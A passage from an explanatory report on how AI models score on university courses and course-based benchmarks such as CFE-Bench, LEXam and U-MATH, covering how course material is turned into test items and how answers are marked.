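| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Course mark | | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Only the weights in this table produce both course marks from the component marks. Both totals earn a B. ChatGPT scored about five points higher than the class on exams and almost 17 points lower on projects. If the course had weighted projects at 50% and exams at 30%, ChatGPT would have scored 77.2% and the class 84.2%, widening the gap from under three points to seven.

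Part of the final exam reused homework problems with new numbers, and ChatGPT scored 97.4% on that part, compared with 86.5% on the written part. It was also given lecture notes selected to match each question. On homework, the researchers used the software's right-or-wrong feedback to improve later attempts. Students get the same feedback, so this is a fair imitation of a student, but it makes the homework score a poor measure of what the model gets right the first time.

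On the projects, ChatGPT averaged 58.5% for code and 65.8% for reports. Its code mostly did the basic job but handled errors badly and did not fit together well as a system. Its reports included unsupported precise figures, such as a controller's settling time of 2.3 seconds, and used methods well beyond the course. Neither repeated attempts nor extra notes helped much.

These project marks are the results most likely to be out of date. MIT's committee wrote in August 2026 that students in its capstone software class can now use AI to build nearly production-quality software in one term, and that some students can afford tools that complete substantial course projects overnight.

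People did a good deal of the work in the Illinois study, although the paper's full title describes ChatGPT as passing the course "on its own". They selected the lecture notes, copied the questions, split the projects into sections and put the answers into the required format. The Miami instructors also attached the files for each assignment. None of these scores measures whether an AI agent could do a course unaided, which would require it to read the syllabus, find the assignments, keep track of deadlines and decide when its work was ready to submit.

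### From courses to a degree

A degree adds another layer of conditions, because students generally have to pass nearly every course. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 30 courses, and that the results are independent, so that passing one says nothing about the chance of passing another. The chance of passing all 30 is then

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

On average, the model would fail 1.5 of the 30 courses. If it could resit each failed course once, with the same chance of success, its chance of passing each course would rise to $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and its chance of passing all 30 would rise to about 93%.

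The course results are probably not independent, because the same model takes every course. If it can't read a circuit diagram in one course, it probably can't in the next. Because of shared weaknesses like this, failures tend to occur together, which raises the chance of passing all 30 courses above 21%. If the model either passed every course or failed every course, that chance would be 95%.

The courses are also unlikely to be equally hard for the model. If it were certain to fail one, for example because of a compulsory laboratory, its chance of completing the degree would be zero even if its average pass rate across the 30 courses were 95%. Resits wouldn't help, since it would fail the laboratory again. An average pass rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could complete a degree unless it comes with a list of the courses the model fails.

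The EPFL figures for whole programmes have this problem. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed between 80% and 100% of the sampled courses in each programme. (The paper's text gives 83% as the minimum, but the figure for first-year engineering was 80%.) It passed all nine sampled courses in the physics Bachelor's programme, but only five at a pass mark of 60% and three at 70%. The sample also included only eight of that programme's 26 required courses.

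Pimbblet and Morrell (2024), in *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, tested GPT-4 on the whole three-year physics BSc at the University of Hull in England. The degree has 18 modules of equal size, each with a pass mark of 40%. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they gave the model the exams and coursework under a policy of "maximal cheating". They reworded questions, split them into parts, coached the model and asked for longer answers, but did not edit the final output. They marked the work themselves using the official schemes. As physics lecturers they could steer the model better than most students, so they regard the results as a kind of upper limit.

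| | Weight in degree | GPT-4's average | Modules failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0% | 55% | 2 of 6 |
| Second year | 30% | 69% | 2 of 6 |
| Third year | 70% | 64% | 1 of 6 |

The third-year average counts the final project as zero. The overall mark is about 65%, which in Britain is an upper second, the second-highest class of degree and one that many employers ask for. The results give 57% for one second-year module, but the marks listed for its parts add up to about 75%. Correcting this arithmetic error raises the degree mark to about 66%, which is still an upper second.

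Yet GPT-4 did not pass the degree. It failed four modules because it could not do compulsory laboratory work, although its overall mark in each was between 55% and 60%. It failed the final project because it could not sit the oral exam. A student with these results would not have got past the first year. All the failures come from two rules about attendance, so the 18 results are far from independent trials.

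GPT-4's marks in the modules it passed ranged from 45% in introductory astronomy to 93% in a quantum mechanics module with a large programming component. It scored 85% or more on nearly all the programming work. It struggled with multi-step problems and with diagrams, which ChatGPT could not process as images during the test. In astronomy it scored only 20% on coursework that required students to plan and carry out a night of observations.

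Pimbblet and Morrell point out that a cheating student could attend the laboratories and use GPT-4 for the rest. Supervised exams would make this harder, but under Hull's weights the student might need very few marks from them. In the first-year mechanics module, GPT-4 scored 89% on coursework worth 40% of the mark. That contributes 35.6 points, so the student would need only about 7% on the exam to reach the pass mark of 40. In the electricity and magnetism module, GPT-4 earned 43.7 points toward the module mark from two programming tasks, enough to pass with a zero on the exam. Requiring a minimum mark on the supervised exam would prevent this without changing the weights.

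### Submitting AI answers under students' names

The Miami and Hull markers knew they were grading a model. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at the University of Reading, in England, in which researchers put GPT-4's answers through the ordinary examination system without telling the markers. The university created accounts for 33 fake students, and the researchers submitted 63 scripts in five psychology modules from all three years of the degree, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students.

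Students took these exams at home, with access to books and the internet. Four modules with large classes set short-answer questions or essays, and the final-year module had 42 students. In the short-answer exams, students wrote four answers of up to 200 words in two and a half hours. In the essay exams, they had eight hours to write 1,500 words.

The researchers used one standard prompt for each type of exam and asked for references to the academic literature. GPT-4 tended to write too much for the short answers and too little for the essays, so they adjusted the word limits in the prompts and sometimes told it to continue. They removed reference lists but otherwise submitted the text unedited, which made it easier to detect than text edited by a student.

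The markers missed 94% of the AI scripts and flagged about four. The AI scripts scored on average half a grade boundary higher than the real students' scripts, which is roughly five marks because British degree classes are mostly ten marks wide. Compared with random groups of the same number of student scripts from the same module, the AI scripts did better 83.4% of the time.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could earn normal marks from normal markers. It is weaker evidence about students' unaided ability, because the real students could also have used AI. The final-year result rests on only three AI scripts, and the study covers exams in five modules, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have completed any of the three years. Unlike Hull's test, though, it was realistic in that students in these modules could have submitted the AI's answers from home.

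### Credible and correct answers

MIT's committee found that AI can produce "credible solutions" to almost any written assignment, a finding based mostly on the experience of people at the university. Its members, who included faculty from every school as well as students and staff, met weekly in spring 2026. They held listening sessions, ran surveys and looked at what other universities were doing. They did not report giving a model a set of MIT assignments and marking the answers, and they gave no percentage. A 2023 paper, later withdrawn, had claimed a perfect score for GPT-4 on questions from MIT's mathematics and computer science courses.

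Instructors who have set and marked a problem set for years can judge well whether an AI answer looks like a student's, but without checking they can say less reliably how often such answers are right across hundreds of courses. The committee did not define "credible", which ordinarily means that a reader would accept the answer as a serious attempt. A correct answer also has to agree with the reference solution.

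Even an expert reader can mistake a wrong answer for a correct one. Aaronson's teaching assistant at first gave GPT-4 full marks for its faulty density matrix. EPFL staff who marked GPT-4's longer answers compared some of them to those of students who write down everything related to the keywords in a question in the hope of getting points. In a spring 2026 survey of the MIT community with about 8,200 respondents, 39% leaned towards calling AI unreliable and 21% towards calling it reliable.

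The difference matters more for some assignments than for others. In the Miami programming course, even a bad answer to a career assignment earns 100%, because students get full credit for submitting one. Essay markers can reward a well-organised argument even when they disagree with it. A physics answer with a wrong number loses marks however convincing the working looks, although partial credit may recover some of them.

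Credible AI answers, even wrong ones, make it harder for an instructor to tell whether homework is a student's own. Students make mistakes too, so an error does little to show who wrote a solution.

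## How course material becomes a benchmark, and which subjects it covers

The MIT committee judged AI answers credible without marking a set of them. Calculating a percentage correct requires a fixed set of questions with reference solutions. People who build such a set usually pick courses, get permission, transcribe the papers, split up the questions, discard some, check the rest and decide whether to publish. Most of these steps remove something that students on the course had to do, so the score measures a narrower ability than the course mark does.

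Gao and colleagues were unusually careful in building CFE-Bench, which has 305 text questions and 144 with pictures. Seventeen annotators spent 945 hours on it.

### Choosing courses and getting permission

Gao and colleagues took homework and exam questions from university course webpages, looking for ones that instructors had used repeatedly and had written solutions for. Repeated use is a reasonable sign of quality, since students tend to find the ambiguities and wrong answers in a problem set within a year or two. But it also gives solutions more time to spread online, where they may end up in a model's training data.

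This method favours courses that post worked solutions online. Physics and mathematics courses often do, while a history seminar may post only a reading list and essay titles. This probably helps explain why physics and mathematics make up most of CFE-Bench, although it covers more than 20 subjects.

Researchers who work with one university can use less neatly packaged material, but they need the university's consent. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a law benchmark built from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. The exams, from 2016 to 2023, were already on the university's public website, and the dean of the law school approved their use and publication. The researchers left out students' answers, and university restrictions prevented them from getting students' marks. A model's score on these exams therefore can't be compared with the original students' results,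 although Fan and colleagues ran a separate small test with people.

At EPFL, staff volunteered their own material, and those who did may differ from colleagues who refused, for example by being more relaxed about old exams becoming public. Lecturers who reuse the same questions every year have a good reason to refuse, and their questions are the least likely to be in a model's training data.

### Transcribing papers and figures

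A typical source is a PDF full of equations and drawings. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) used two PDF-reading programs and a Gemini model to recover the layout, figures and symbols of engineering problems. They then checked every question, diagram and solution by hand against the original.

A problem can be transcribed exactly and still be misread if its notation was defined elsewhere. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes research papers that define their own $E(\cdot,\cdot)$ and $V(\cdot)$, which look like expectation and variance out of context. The researchers had a language model collect each paper's definitions in a reference table, then added the relevant ones to the problem. Exam questions can have a smaller version of this fault when they rely on a convention introduced in lectures. Adding the definition makes the question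 fair to an outsider, but it also supplies something that students had to remember.

More questions are lost because of figures than for any other reason. Builders can drop questions with figures, describe the figures in words or give the model the images. EPFL's researchers dropped these questions. *EngiBench* (2025), an engineering benchmark, also excludes them. Its builders argued that many models still handled images unreliably, and they wanted to measure engineering reasoning separately from vision. They also left out problems with long descriptions or large tables that exceeded some models' input limits. These choices make the comparison between models fairer, but they exclude a good deal of engineering by limiting the benchmark to problems that fit in a few paragraphs of text.

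Replacing a figure with a written description keeps the question but does part of the student's work. In a mechanics problem, much of the difficulty may be working out from a sketch which forces act on a beam and where. Once an annotator has written "a 5 kN load acts downwards 2 m from the left support", only the calculation is left.

Two studies suggest that this matters:

- In Geißler, Bien and colleagues' *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), the best model scored 82% on 50 undergraduate thermodynamics questions, but models often did no better than chance on those that required reading a diagram.
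- Li et al., in *EEE-Bench*, tested 17 models on electrical and electronics engineering problems with images. Average scores ranged from 19.48% to 46.78%, and models tended to ignore visual information that they needed.

Both studies tested older models, so they are better evidence that diagrams are hard for models than of how hard they are for models today. *Challenges for AI in Multimodal STEM Assessments* (de Chillaz, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) takes a more detailed approach, labelling by hand the type of image in each of 201 university questions and its role in the problem. With such labels, researchers can report accuracy separately for questions where the picture is essential and those where it is only decorative.

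Some benchmark builders also translate the course material. Gabay and colleagues translated the Tel Aviv data structures exams before testing models on them. Fan and colleagues did not translate their law exams, because a slight shift in the meaning of a legal term can change the answer. Their German and English questions come from different exams.

### Splitting questions into items

An exam question with parts (a) to (d) can become one benchmark item or four. Benchmark builders who split it must decide whether to give the model the correct answer to (a) before asking (b). Students don't get that answer during an exam, but a good marker gives them credit for applying a correct method to a wrong earlier result. Gao and colleagues kept multi-part questions whole, which is why CFE-Bench has both a variable accuracy and a question accuracy.

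The Zurich law exams show how much the cutting can affect a score. They contained 2,867 open questions, 398 multiple-choice questions and 363 true/false questions. Most of the multiple-choice questions gave facts followed by a series of statements. Three of the researchers separated the facts from the statements by hand, then generated new questions at random, each with two to five statements and a list of possible verdicts on them. This turned the 761 multiple-choice and true/false questions into 4,696 items, about six for each original. Since these items reuse the same statements, they carry less information than 4,696 separate questions would.

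For 385 questions with five statements each, Fan and colleagues kept the facts and statements the same and changed only the number of options:

| Options | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 22.6% | 45.2% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 21.8% | 35.6% |

Five statements, each true or false, have $2^5 = 32$ possible combinations, so the 32-option version lists every one. The model can't eliminate anything and has to judge all five statements correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability $q$, and its mistakes are independent, its score is $q^5$. Gemini's 35.6% then corresponds to

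$$q = 0.356^{1/5} \approx 0.81$$

and GPT-4o's 21.8% to about 0.74. On the same legal statements, then, Gemini could be reported as 81% correct, 69% correct or 36% correct. None of these figures is wrong, but only the first resembles what a student would get on a paper that gave a point for each statement.

### Filtering

Builders next decide which questions to discard. Besides multiple-choice questions and those without a checkable answer, Gao and colleagues removed easy ones.

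Removing easy questions is sensible when the aim is to rank strong models, because a question that every model gets right doesn't help rank them. But it lowers every score, by an amount that depends on which questions the builders count as easy. Suppose a course has 100 questions, 40 of them easy, and a model gets 38 of the easy ones and 36 of the other 60 right. It scores 74% on the full course and 60% on the filtered set. A student's mark on the same course would include the easy questions, which instructors set partly so that students who have learned the basics can pass.

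If builders use AI models to filter out easy questions, the remaining questions are those that the models got wrong, including some they got wrong by chance. The resulting set is harder for those models and closely related ones than for others.

This stage usually removes proofs too. Proofs may make up most of the homework in a pure mathematics course, so a "mathematics" score based on final answers mainly measures calculation. Statistics has the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on four statistics exams but left Advanced Placement Statistics out of the accuracy results because all of its questions are free-response. On the other three exams, which were multiple choice, Grok 4.3 scored highest overall, at 78.1%, and Gemini 2.0 scored lowest, at 54.8%.

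Benchmark builders can keep proofs if they are willing to mark them. StatEval's course-level part has 22,262 problems, including over 10,000 proofs and nearly 6,000 calculations. Fan and colleagues also kept open law questions, with almost no filtering, and the reference answers to these average 248 words. Both groups had to use language models to mark the responses, which has its own difficulties. None of these collections includes work that students do with equipment, in a group or over several weeks.

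### Expert review and release

Gao and colleagues' 945 hours average about 2.1 hours per question in the final set of 449, although some of that time presumably went to questions they rejected. Reviewers have to check that each question makes sense without the rest of the problem set, that the reference solution is right, and that the final answer is in a form someone can verify.

This limits how large a carefully checked benchmark can be. At the same rate, reviewing StatEval's 22,262 course-level problems would take one person about 47,000 hours, more than 20 years of full-time work. Lu and colleagues, who also had 84,179 problems from 6,953 research articles, used a chain of language-model programs with human checks at some stages. Large collections made this way cover far more topics, but each answer has usually been checked less, and an incorrect reference solution causes correct responses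 to be marked wrong.

Review also makes the questions clearer. A student in an exam can be unsure what a question means and get no useful answer from the invigilator. Several people have usually reviewed benchmark questions to remove such ambiguities. This helps in measuring physics knowledge, but it makes the score slightly less informative about how a model copes with a real exam paper.

The last decision is whether to publish the benchmark. Fan and colleagues released all their questions, reference answers and marking code so that others can find errors and repeat the results, but anyone can also download them to train a model. Lu and colleagues used parts of StatEval as training data and as a library that models could consult, and both improved performance on statistics problems. These are useful purposes for a collection of solved problems, but a model trained on part of the collection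 has to be tested on something else.

Keeping questions secret makes them usable for longer, but outsiders then have to trust the benchmark's builders about what the questions are like and whether the solutions are correct. A compromise is to publish a sample and keep the rest secret.

### The CFE-Bench score and a class mark

In results Gao and colleagues published in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.69% of questions fully correct. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.46%, and the best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 47.44%. On the text questions alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 53%, GPT-5.2 51% and Grok 4 48%.

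On questions with pictures, Qwen3.5 scored 45%, not far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but most other open-weight models that accept images scored around 10% or less. An average over the whole set hides this failure, since a model could do reasonably well on text and still be nearly useless on the third of the questions that have pictures.

Small gaps between models say little. The difference between the two Gemini models is 19 questions out of 449. The standard error of a score near 60% on a set of this size is

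$$\sqrt{\frac{0.597 \times 0.403}{449}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The lead of 4.2 points is therefore suggestive, and a different 449 questions could have reduced it a good deal.

Stronger models have appeared since February, so 59.69% almost certainly understates what the best ones would now get. Other tests give some idea of the progress. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, and Opus 4.6 between 92% and 94%. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that specialists wrote to be difficult for AI. None of these tests is a course benchmark, and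 their results can't be converted into a CFE-Bench score.

The 16,000-token limit on thinking probably also lowered scores, since a long derivation can use up the tokens before it reaches an answer. Students also lose marks when they run out of time, but instructors choose a time limit to suit each exam, while CFE-Bench applies the same limit to a two-line problem and a page of quantum mechanics.

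It would be natural to read 59.69% as a weak pass, or perhaps a D. There are several reasons not to:

- Gao and colleagues removed the easy questions, which would have raised the mark in any course.
- Question accuracy gives nothing for a partly correct answer, whereas a human marker would often give points for a correct method.
- The questions come from many courses, in more than 20 subjects and at different levels. No class has sat them together, so there is no pass mark and no class average. The hardest question may come from a course that the typical student in the easiest one would never take.
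- Proofs, laboratories and projects count towards real course marks and are missing here.

The first two of these lower the score relative to a class mark for the same ability, and the last probably raises it. There is no reliable way to work out the net effect. A model that scores 59.69% could earn a high mark in one of the source courses and fail another. Finding out how it would do in a particular course would require giving it that course's complete assessment, as the researchers in Tübingen and Kaiserslautern did with their exams.

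Researchers sometimes set their own standard instead of using a pass mark. Geißler and colleagues required 95% on their thermodynamics questions before considering a model competent to tutor students unsupervised. The best model's 82% would earn a good grade in most courses, but a tutor who is wrong about nearly one question in five would regularly mislead students.

The mix of subjects also affects the total score. Wasiq and colleagues have 696 engineering problems: 236 on thermodynamics, 171 on dynamics, 100 on the mechanics of materials, 96 on heat and mass transfer and 93 on fluid mechanics. The two models they tested did better on thermodynamics and mechanics of materials, which supply 48% of the problems, and worst on fluids and heat transfer, which supply 27%. An average over all the problems is therefore higher than one that counts each subject equally. For most benchmarks, such weights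 follow from how many usable problems each textbook or course provided, rather than from a deliberate choice.

The number of questions on each exam can also change how models rank. In *Beyond Accuracy*, each exam counted in proportion to its number of questions, and no model was best on all three, so a longer version of one exam could have put a different model first.

### Unpublished problems and saturated ones

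*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2025) is built from 1,100 unpublished university mathematics problems from current US curricula, a fifth of them with images. The problems are open-ended rather than multiple choice. The best accuracy was 93.1% on the text problems and 58.5% on those with images.

If a single model matched both figures, it would score 86.2% overall:

$$0.8 \times 93.1 + 0.2 \times 58.5 \approx 86.2$$

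If half of the problems had images, the same model would score 75.8%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many problems with images the benchmark includes. Separate scores for problems with and without images, which Chernyshev and colleagues report, would be more informative.

Images cannot fully explain the gap in scores between U-MATH and CFE-Bench. On text alone, the best model of mid-2025 scored 93.1% on U-MATH, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, scored 64.9% on CFE-Bench. CFE-Bench excludes easy questions, covers more subjects, and requires models to get every part of a question right, and these differences must account for much of the gap. Benchmarks described as "university level" can therefore vary widely in difficulty.

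MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is an older and much broader test. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, gives its size as 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, or about 280 per subject. The questions range from secondary school to professional level and cover subjects including law, medicine, history and philosophy. Each has four options, so a program can mark the whole test in moments, and random guessing scores about 25%.

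For several years, MMLU was the score developers quoted most when they released a model. It is now saturated, meaning the leading models all score too close to the top for the results to distinguish them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which describes Humanity's Last Exam, reports that models score above 90% on MMLU and gives this as a reason for building a harder test.

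A saturated benchmark has two problems besides leaving little room for higher scores. First, some reference answers are wrong, which hardly mattered when models scored 50%. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%, and one that scores 99% has probably learned some of the mistakes. Second, the remaining differences between models are small compared with random variation in scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, CAISI found scores of 87% to 96% for four models from 2026. Opus 4.6 got 91% and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90%, a difference of about two questions, while the standard error of each score is about two percentage points.

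MMLU's questions have four options, no diagrams and mostly short solutions. A score above 90% shows that a model is very good at such questions, which is a real achievement, since the best models in 2020 got fewer than half right. It is much weaker evidence that the model has mastered the subject, because MMLU doesn't test essays, derivations or laboratory work.

Course benchmarks are also approaching saturation, although at different speeds. The text part of U-MATH was close to saturation by July 2025. In *UGPhysics*, published in February 2025, the best of 31 models got 49.8% of undergraduate physics problems right. That model was o1-mini, a small early reasoning model, so the figure now mainly shows how hard the problems were for models at the start of 2025. Benchmark builders can add harder questions, but each round makes the test less like an ordinary course.

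### Subjects covered and subjects missing

The table lists the main collections of course-level questions. Sizes count items, which are not equally long.

| Collection | Subject | Level | Item types | Language | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE-Bench | Over 20 science, maths and engineering subjects, mostly physics and maths | University | Worked problems with checkable answers, about a third with images | English | 449 |
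| U-MATH, Chernyshev and colleagues | Mathematics | University | Open-ended, a fifth with images | English | 1,100 |
| *UGPhysics* | Physics, 13 areas | Undergraduate | Seven types of answer | English and Chinese | 5,520 |
| *PhysUniBench* (2025) | Physics | Undergraduate | Problems with diagrams | English and Chinese | 3,304 |
| StatEval, Lu and colleagues | Statistics, probability, machine learning | 9,382 undergraduate, 12,880 graduate | Proofs, calculations, short answers, fill-in, multiple choice; text only | English | 22,262 |
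| EngVQA, Wasiq and colleagues | Five mechanical engineering subjects | University | Multi-step problems with diagrams | English | 696 |
| *SoM-1K* (2025) | Strength of materials | University | Problems with diagrams | English | About 1,000 |
| Tel Aviv exams, Gabay and colleagues | Data structures | Undergraduate | Multiple choice and short answers | Translated into English | 552 with solutions |
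| EPFL collection, Borges and colleagues | 50 courses, mostly science and engineering | Bachelor's, Master's, online | Multiple choice and open questions; no diagrams | English and French | 5,579 |
| LEXam, Fan and colleagues | Law, 116 courses | Bachelor's and Master's | 2,841 essays and other open questions, 4,696 multiple choice | German and English | 7,537 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | School to professional | Four-option multiple choice | English | 15,908 |

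Physics has the best coverage, with two collections of thousands of problems each and a large share of CFE-Bench. Its exam questions suit a benchmark well because most end in a checkable number or formula. Most mathematics collections leave out proofs, so they cover less of the subject than they appear to. Statistics had little coverage until recently. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that statistical problems made up less than 3% of recent reasoning benchmarks, and many of those were isolated probability puzzles.

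Engineering coverage is uneven. Several collections cover mechanics, heat and materials, and EEE-Bench covers electrical and electronic engineering, but all of them consist of textbook-style problems. Engineering students also design things, choose between imperfect options and defend their choices to a supervisor, and none of that produces a single answer to compare with a reference.

In computer science, models do a great deal of programming, and there are many tests of it. But those tests mostly consist of tasks that a computer can check by running the code, and they come from software projects or coding websites more often than from university courses. The theoretical part of the degree has less coverage. Gabay and colleagues' exams cover one course, and the tested set excludes questions that asked students to explain or prove something.

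Mixed collections such as CFE-Bench include chemistry and biology, but the table lists no large course-based set for either subject. Chemistry exams often ask students to draw molecules or reaction mechanisms, which are awkward to transcribe and mark, and much of the assessment in both subjects takes place in the laboratory.

Law has one substantial collection, LEXam, which is unlike earlier sets of legal questions. Of the nine that Fan and colleagues list, eight consist of true/false or multiple-choice questions, and the ninth deals only with privacy, with answers averaging 140 words. GPT-5 scored highest on LEXam's open questions, with 70.2 out of 100. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. The earlier calculation with five statements shows how much the 16-option format lowers these scores.

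The humanities have almost nothing comparable. MMLU includes history and philosophy, but only as multiple-choice questions, and top models already score near the maximum. Two broad surveys of benchmarks give a rough idea of the imbalance. In the survey by Ni and colleagues, the chapter on the humanities and social sciences opens with law, intellectual property, education and psychology. Ye and colleagues give history and philosophy benchmarks about a page each, compared with four pages for law, five for chemistry and six for the life sciences. Page counts are a crude measure, since mathematics and statistics together get only two.

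The shortage has practical causes. Two good history essays on the same question can reach opposite conclusions from different evidence, so a single reference solution helps little, and expert markers are expensive and disagree with one another. Law falls between history and subjects with a single right answer. An exam question in contract law has a limited number of issues that a good answer should raise, and Zurich's professors had already written model answers that set them out. Economics exams could probably be made into benchmarks in the same way, at least when the questions have a definite solution, as Landsburg's do, but lecturers who rely on unfamiliar questions have a strong reason not to publish them.

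Most of the collections are in English, and Chinese is the next most common language. Fan and colleagues found that every group of models did better on the English law questions than on the German ones, with the widest gap among the smallest models. The German questions come from different exams and more often concern Swiss law, so some of the gap may be due to the law rather than the language. Separating the two effects would require testing models on the same exam in both languages, with a translation that preserves the legal meaning.

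## Deciding whether an answer is correct

A benchmark score counts the responses that a marker accepted, so it reflects the marker's mistakes as well as the model's. Marking mistakes can matter more than the differences between models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) fixed the marking and removed faulty questions from a sample of 100 undergraduate physics problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 83% to 92%.

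### Five ways to mark an answer

Each of the common marking methods makes its own kind of mistake.

| Method | How it works | Passes a wrong answer when | Fails a right answer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option matching | A program compares the chosen letter with the key | the model guesses well | the program can't find the letter in the response |
| Numerical tolerance | A program accepts any number close enough to the reference | a wrong method gives a nearby value | units or rounding differ |
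| Symbolic equivalence | A program checks whether two formulas are equal | an assumption used to simplify them doesn't hold | the program can't read or simplify the formula |
| Model judge | A language model compares the response with the reference solution | a fluent response hides an error | the answer looks unlike the reference |
| Human marking | An expert awards points under a scheme | the marker overlooks an error | the marker misreads an unusual method |

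A numerical tolerance usually takes the form $|x - r| \le \varepsilon |r|$, where $x$ is the response, $r$ the reference and $\varepsilon$ the permitted relative error. One physics problem is to find how fast a diver hits the water from a 10 m board and how long the fall takes. With gravity at 9.8 m/s², the answers are 14 m/s and 1.43 s. Someone who rounds gravity to 10 gets 14.14 m/s and 1.41 s, both about 1% off. These values pass with a tolerance of 2% but fail with 0.5%, and neither tolerance is obviously right.

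Formulas are harder to mark because the same quantity can be written in many ways. In a problem from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. The reference gives the tension as $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second expression by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the first. PHYBench's rule-based marker, which scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the reference, gave the answer zero.

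A program that subtracts one formula from the other and checks for zero would handle the rope, but it can fail on an integral. Chernyshev and colleagues give an example in which the reference answer is

$$\frac{\cot^4(10x)}{42} + \frac{\cot^6(10x)}{63} + C$$

and a model's answer simplifies to

$$\frac{\csc^6(10x)}{63} - \frac{\csc^4(10x)}{42} + C.$$

Without the constants $C$, the two answers differ by 1/126. Since $C$ can be any number, both are correct, but the program has to account for that.

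Human markers can recognise all of these cases and give credit for part of an answer. They still make mistakes, as the Tübingen assistant did on exercise 3, and they don't always agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement in mathematics competitions where each solution either passes or fails.

### Comparing values instead of whole solutions

Gao and colleagues tested three ways of using a model judge on CFE-Bench. They had experts label Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the 305 text-only questions as correct or incorrect, then tested all three methods with the same small judge model. The counts below are averages over repeated runs.

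| What the judge compared | Agreement with experts | Wrong responses passed | Right responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values extracted from the response, with the reference values | 98.03% | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| The whole response, with the reference values | 96.72% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| The whole response, with the whole reference solution | 89.67% | 20.5 | 11 |

The most accurate procedure uses a list, written by annotators, of the quantities each question asks for, with a description, type and correct value for each. The judge first extracts these quantities from the response without seeing the correct values. A separate prompt is then used to check whether each extracted value is equivalent to the correct one.

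The question about the block, the puck and the wall shows why this helps. Let $\ell$ be the distance from the block to the wall at one collision, and let $v$ and $V$ be the speeds of the puck and the block just after it. The puck bounces off the wall and meets the advancing block again at a distance

$$\ell' = \ell\,\frac{v - V}{v + V}.$$

An elastic collision preserves the relative speed of the two bodies, so their new speeds satisfy $v' - V' = v + V$. Multiplying the two equations shows that $\ell(v - V)$ has the same value after every collision. After the first collision it is $Lv_0$, where $v_0$ is the block's initial speed. At closest approach the block has almost stopped and the puck has nearly all the energy, so the puck's speed is $v_0\sqrt{M/m}$. Dividing $Lv_0$ by this speed gives the reference answer, $L\sqrt{m/M}$.

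Suppose a response instead treats $\ell v$ as constant. This approximation is good later, when the puck is much faster than the block, but bad at the start, when the puck moves at about $2v_0$ and the block at about $v_0$. The response would set the constant to $2Lv_0$ and get a closest approach of $2L\sqrt{m/M}$. If the block is 100 times as heavy as the puck, that is $0.2L$ instead of the correct $0.1L$.

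Almost everything else in this response would be right, including the energy argument and the square root. Gao and colleagues suggest that judges pass such responses because many correct steps surround the wrong value, the reference solution in the prompt makes it easy to match on superficial similarity, and fluent writing is persuasive. A judge given only $2L\sqrt{m/M}$ and $L\sqrt{m/M}$ to compare avoids these distractions.

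Extraction marked more correct responses wrong than checking the whole response against the reference values did. One possible cause is the extraction prompt's instruction that the judge remove units from numbers. A response of 100 cm could then become 100 and fail against a reference of 1 m. Any comparison of final values also passes correct answers that the model reached by wrong reasoning.

Marks that are too high and too low partly cancel in the total score, as they did when GPT-4 marked EPFL's open answers. When GPT-4 compared whole solutions, it marked 31.5 of the 305 responses wrongly, but this raised the score by only 9.5 responses, or 3.1 percentage points. The extraction method lowered the score by 1.1 points.

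### Giving credit for part of a question

Once every value has been marked, the benchmark's builders still have to combine them. On the combined text and picture questions, the share of values correct was between 5.3 and 7.7 points higher than question accuracy for the ten models that Gao and colleagues list. If $Q$ is question accuracy and $s$ is the average share of values correct on the questions a model fails, the share of values correct is

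$$A = Q + (1 - Q)s.$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $A$ is 66.0% and $Q$ is 59.7%, so $s$ is about 16%. This means the model got about a sixth of the required values right, on average, on the questions it failed. For the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick, $s$ is about 6%. Many questions ask for only one value, so they allow no partial credit under either measure.

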